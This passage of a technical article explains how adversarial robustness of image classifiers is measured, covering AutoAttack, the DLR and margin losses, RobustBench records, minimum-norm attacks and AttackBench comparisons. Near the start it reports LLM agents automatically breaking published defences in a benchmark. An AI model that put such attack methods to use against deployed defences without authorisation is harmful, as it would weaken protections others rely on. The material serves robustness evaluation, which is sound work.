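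The agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial examples. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. This is a lower standard than breaking a defence completely, since a model with 90% clean accuracy would count as broken at 44%.

The newest published results, from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, are much better than the first ones. The table combines both versions.

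| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many published defences. Skill on tidy code is therefore a poor predictor of skill on real research code. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become far more capable since, so current ones probably have higher success rates.

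The first version also recorded where the agents got stuck. They had to run the defence, make it differentiable, apply FGSM and then extend this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defences, respectively. Most of its failures therefore came before the attack itself, in getting the code to run and finding a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. When an agent's gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never found the right fix. The cost was low, from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

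Image classifiers suit this kind of automation because a program can check whether an attack stayed within its budget and changed the label. Rando and colleagues argue that evaluation is harder for language models, which have no single well-defined task to protect. As with image classifiers, defences of language models tend to look much stronger against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones.

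## Which attacks measure robustness today?

Researchers usually compare large numbers of similar models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack measures a model's robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net (EAD) attacks instead measure the distance from each image to the adversarial example they find, but faster minimum-norm attacks now do this better in most cases.

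### One number or a curve

Fixed-budget attacks became standard partly because adversarial training uses a fixed budget, so testing at the same budget is the obvious check. They also take less compute. A 100-step PGD run computes 100 gradients per image, compared with tens of thousands for a full Carlini–Wagner search. Using the same budget everywhere also makes it easy to rank defences by a single number.

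But the ranking may depend on the budget. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for four images have lengths 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on model A, and 0.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0 on model B. At a budget of 0.5, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%, but at a budget of 1, A has 0% and B still has 50%. A minimum-norm attack shows both results because the distances it finds give the robust accuracy at every budget.

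Scionis and colleagues found that this happens with real defences. When they changed the budget from its usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. All ten ImageNet models they ranked in L∞ shifted by at least two places.

### The margin loss inside PGD

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is still in wide use, often without the rest of their attack. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for "C&W (with 30 steps under ℓ∞ norm)". In tests like this, the name usually means PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy:

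CW(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

PGD raises this loss until a wrong class scores higher than the correct class y. The projection keeps the perturbation within the budget, so the attack needs no distance term and no weight c. It therefore doesn't find the smallest perturbation that would cause a misclassification.

The choice of loss matters more than many refinements of PGD. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness with three losses, including a new one called DLR. They compared PGD with momentum to APGD, their version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

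| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average by more than 4 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 1 or 2.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein showed the same effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

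Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem by dividing the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier picture of a cat, with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/300, which is the same:

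| Loss | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 400, 200, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Adding a constant to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged. If an attack moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the loss becomes 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is positive because the model now gives a wrong answer.

Scale is a smaller problem for the margin loss than the table suggests. In L∞, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the margin loss by 100 does not change its steps unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent. Scale matters more in the original Carlini–Wagner attack, where logits 100 times larger require a weight c 100 times smaller. DLR's advantage inside PGD probably comes from its denominator, which varies with the image and so changes the direction of the gradient. On individual models,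 the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR at reducing robust accuracy, and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, with a different denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Without this change, if the target t were fox, the third-highest class, the denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1 however the logits moved.

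### The four parts of AutoAttack

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

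AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

| Component | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps within the budget | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Gradient steps towards one wrong class at a time | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Gradient-based search for the smallest perturbation | Nine runs of 100 steps |
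| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so AutoAttack still partly relies on that approach. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can find adversarial examples that the other three miss because of gradient masking. The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that all the earlier ones failed on. An image counts as robust if all four fail. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries on the defences they tested, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model.

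Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences. To make evaluation with a fixed attack more reliable, it accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop before making a prediction. These rules exclude most defences with the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues described. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

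The table gives the highest entries for four tests. The L∞ results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are from April 2026, and the other two are from July 2026, when Bunzel (2026) compared the listed models with undefended ones in *VanillaBench*.

| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
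| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scores 44.04% on the same list, so the L∞ record has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. The record model is much larger and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

The list may no longer show the best results. Bunzel notes that the newest model on it dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on a billion images. It reached 71.0% on ImageNet in L∞ under AutoAttack, apparently with the usual budget, which is about 9 points above the top ImageNet entry. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reports that transformers can surpass the kind of network that leads the CIFAR lists.

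Stronger attacks have lowered some AutoAttack results:

| Model | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top CIFAR-100 entry | 42.67% | 42.66% | MALT, a newer general attack |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with substitute gradients |
| Neural ODE defence, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus APGD examples transferred from the model it builds on |
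| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | One restart of APGD and 30 of Square Attack |

On the RobustBench CIFAR-100 list, MALT fooled the top model on one more image in 10,000 than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the limit of current attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The larger drops in robust accuracy occurred on defences with an unusual component. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a network's internal features, which also removes gradients that attacks use.

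Bunzel uses AutoAttack's figures and so names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model in L∞, but an adapted attack puts it second. The L2 and ImageNet records above also belong to MeanSparse models. Adapted attacks lowered other MeanSparse results by 2 to 3 points, so these two records may be too high by a similar amount.

### Faster searches for the smallest perturbation

Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the Carlini–Wagner attack's slow search for the weight c by adjusting the size of the perturbation directly.

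Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), adjusts the direction and length of an L2 perturbation separately. At each step, it uses the gradient to update the direction, then rescales the perturbation to that step's length. If the result fools the model, DDN reduces the length by 5% for the next step. Otherwise, it increases the length by 5%.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the shortest successful perturbation has a length of 0.190. If DDN starts with a perturbation of length 1 that already points in the right direction, 32 reductions bring the length to 0.194, and the attack still succeeds. The next length, 0.184, fails, so DDN lengthens the perturbation to 0.193. It keeps crossing the boundary, and each successful length is slightly shorter than the last. DDN came first among untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition at the NIPS conference.

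*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) alternately changes the limit on the perturbation's size and takes a gradient step, projecting the result back within that limit. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, describes FMN as starting from the original image with no limit on the perturbation's size.

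Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the correct class's remaining lead by the size of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the lead is 0.6 and the slopes are 3 and 1. The appropriate measure of the gradient depends on the norm:

| Norm of the perturbation | Size of the gradient | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest slope, 3 | 0.20 |
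| L2 | Euclidean length, 3.16 | 0.19 |
| L∞ | Sum of slopes, 4 | 0.15 |

These estimates are exact here because the example is linear. On a real network, FMN has to correct them as the slopes change. Pintor, Roli and colleagues report that FMN finds smaller perturbations and runs faster than earlier L0, L1 and L∞ attacks, and that its results are similar to those of the best L2 attacks.

The L0 norm needed a different approach. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation:

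Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged pixel counts as zero. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total by shrinking small changes. The attack also resets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold when the image fools the model and lowering it otherwise. This adjustment avoids the need to rerun a full L2 attack each time pixels are frozen, which Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack has to do.

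### Why the pixel range matters in L1

A valid perturbation must stay within the budget and keep every pixel between 0 and 1. In L∞, these two limits together give each pixel a narrower range, so clipping is exact. In L1, typical budgets allow such large changes to single pixels that perturbations often push pixels to 0 or 1.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that established L1 versions of PGD are weakened by handling the L1 budget and the pixel range separately. Suppose four pixels are all at 0.5, the L1 budget is 2, and raising the pixels moves the score at rates of 3, 2, 1 and 1. If the attack ignores the pixel range, its best step uses the whole budget to raise the first pixel to 2.5. Clipping then brings that pixel back to 1, so the final change uses only a quarter of the budget and moves the score by 1.5. An attack that accounts for both limits together raises all four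 pixels to 1 and moves the score by 3.5.

Croce and Hein derived an exact projection onto the region where both limits hold and used it to build an L1 version of APGD. Results from this attack showed that earlier papers had overestimated L1 robustness. They also combined the attack with an L1 version of Square Attack to make an L1 counterpart of AutoAttack.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

*AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and saves the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack's own code returns a worse one. Fixed-budget attacks run at ten perturbation budgets, within the same pass limit, to find the smallest that works.

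The benchmark combines the best result for each image from all the attacks into one curve. An attack's optimality score shows how close its own curve comes:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A and A_best are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve, up to ε₀. Suppose the best distances for five correctly classified images are 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6. Then ε₀ is 2.6 and A_best is the mean distance, 1.34. If another attack finds distances of 0.4, 0.8, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.6, its area is 1.44 and its score is (2.6 − 1.44)/(2.6 − 1.34), or 92%.

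A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better. One very robust image can also raise all the scores. If the last distance were 10 for both attacks, the same small errors on the other images would give a score of 98.6%.

Some of the lower scores look wrong. One implementation of APGD has a score of 66.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, although it made one forward pass and computed no gradients. Its success rate of 5.2% is the model's ordinary error rate, so by the formula its score should be about zero. The high scores are more believable because the attacks had high success rates and several implementations of the same attack gave similar results.

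### Where the older attacks rank, and what they cost

The table compares the best attack for each norm on CIFAR-10 with the older attacks. The Carlini–Wagner L2 score is for the implementation in AdvLib, one of several public attack libraries, averaged over the five models. The benchmark does not rank Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack.

| Norm | Best attack | Score | Older attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
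| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | – | – |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | EAD | 70% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | Carlini–Wagner | 82% |
| L∞ | APGD with targeted DLR | 97.6% | Carlini–Wagner | 62.5% |

PDPGD adjusts the balance between the loss and the distance during a single run, and handles the norm in a separate step much like EAD's shrinkage. Cinà and colleagues list PDPGD, σ-zero, DDN and APGD as the most consistently strong attacks. All the top-ranked attacks vary their step size, and nearly all normalise the gradient or use a similar projection, so the gradient's magnitude does not determine how far they move.

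EAD did better on ImageNet, where it came fifth in L1 with 90.7%. It used about 600 passes per image there and took less than a quarter of PDPGD's running time. On the five CIFAR-10 models, the version in the Foolbox library used between about 440 and 730 passes. EAD therefore stopped well before the limit and might have done better with a longer search.

The comparison puts the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack at a greater disadvantage, because the benchmark limited its whole search to about 1,000 steps, far fewer than its default. Its score therefore measures its performance with limited computation rather than how small a perturbation a full search can find. There is less reason to use the attack in L∞, because the ART library's version was among the five worst L∞ attacks and took longer than any other attack in the published summary tables.

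The next table shows how much the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack's results vary between libraries, on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and an adversarially trained one. It includes DDN for comparison. The success rate counts successful attacks with perturbations of any size.

| Implementation | Score, undefended | Score, trained | Success, trained | Passes, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% | 99.9% | 1,998 |
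| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 100% | 1,560 |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 2,000 |
| ART | 84.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 1,999 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 72.9% | 402 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 96.6% | 100% | 2,000 |

The ART version here found no adversarial example for 39% of the images, even with unlimited perturbations. ART computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately, so each step takes two backward passes and fewer steps fit within the limit. EAD also did worse in ART than in Foolbox, scoring 53% on CIFAR-10.

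Even the best attacks can fail this way. In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in ART, which by default starts each run from five random points and so used up the passes too soon. In L2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% in AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss by default, and 36.2% with the original code, which used cross-entropy.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues used this scoring system to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack adds the most to the score per query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries because running them longer rarely helps.

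In L2, a combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences that had played no part in choosing the attacks. In L1, the number rose from 8 with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000, and in L∞ it reached 10. The comparison uses the whole curve, which favours minimum-norm attacks because AutoAttack is designed to test one budget at a time. Still, it shows that a tester can now get a good curve with about as much computation as AutoAttack needs to test a single budget.

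### When to use the older attacks, and what to check

A full Carlini–Wagner L2 search is still useful for checking the distances that another attack finds, if computing time is not a concern. Its objective is also easy to extend when a defence has an extra part, such as a detector. With a high κ, it can produce high-confidence adversarial examples for a transfer test. DDN is better for a quick L2 measurement, and APGD is better for L∞.

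EAD takes little compute and can check a model that its designers tested only in L∞ or L2. If EAD succeeds with small L1 perturbations, the model is vulnerable in L1, but if it fails, the tester still needs to try L1-APGD or PDPGD. *Auto-ART* used EAD as its only L1 attack in 2026, so it may have underestimated the drop from L∞ to worst-norm accuracy, even though the drop it found was large.

A reader can judge results from either older attack by checking these settings:

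| Setting | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Type of attack | Whether "C&W" means the minimum-norm search or PGD with the margin loss |
| Iterations | The number of steps for each value of c, and whether more steps still reduce the distance |
| Search over c | The starting value and number of rounds (nine by default); one fixed c is not enough |
| Confidence κ | Zero for measuring distances; several values for transfer, with the distance at each |
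| Restarts | The number of starting points, and whether they share a limit on passes |
| EAD's penalty | β, the initial step size and the rule for choosing the output |
| Code | The library, its version and any changed defaults |

The paper should also report the attack's success rate alongside the mean distance, because the mean excludes images on which the attack failed.
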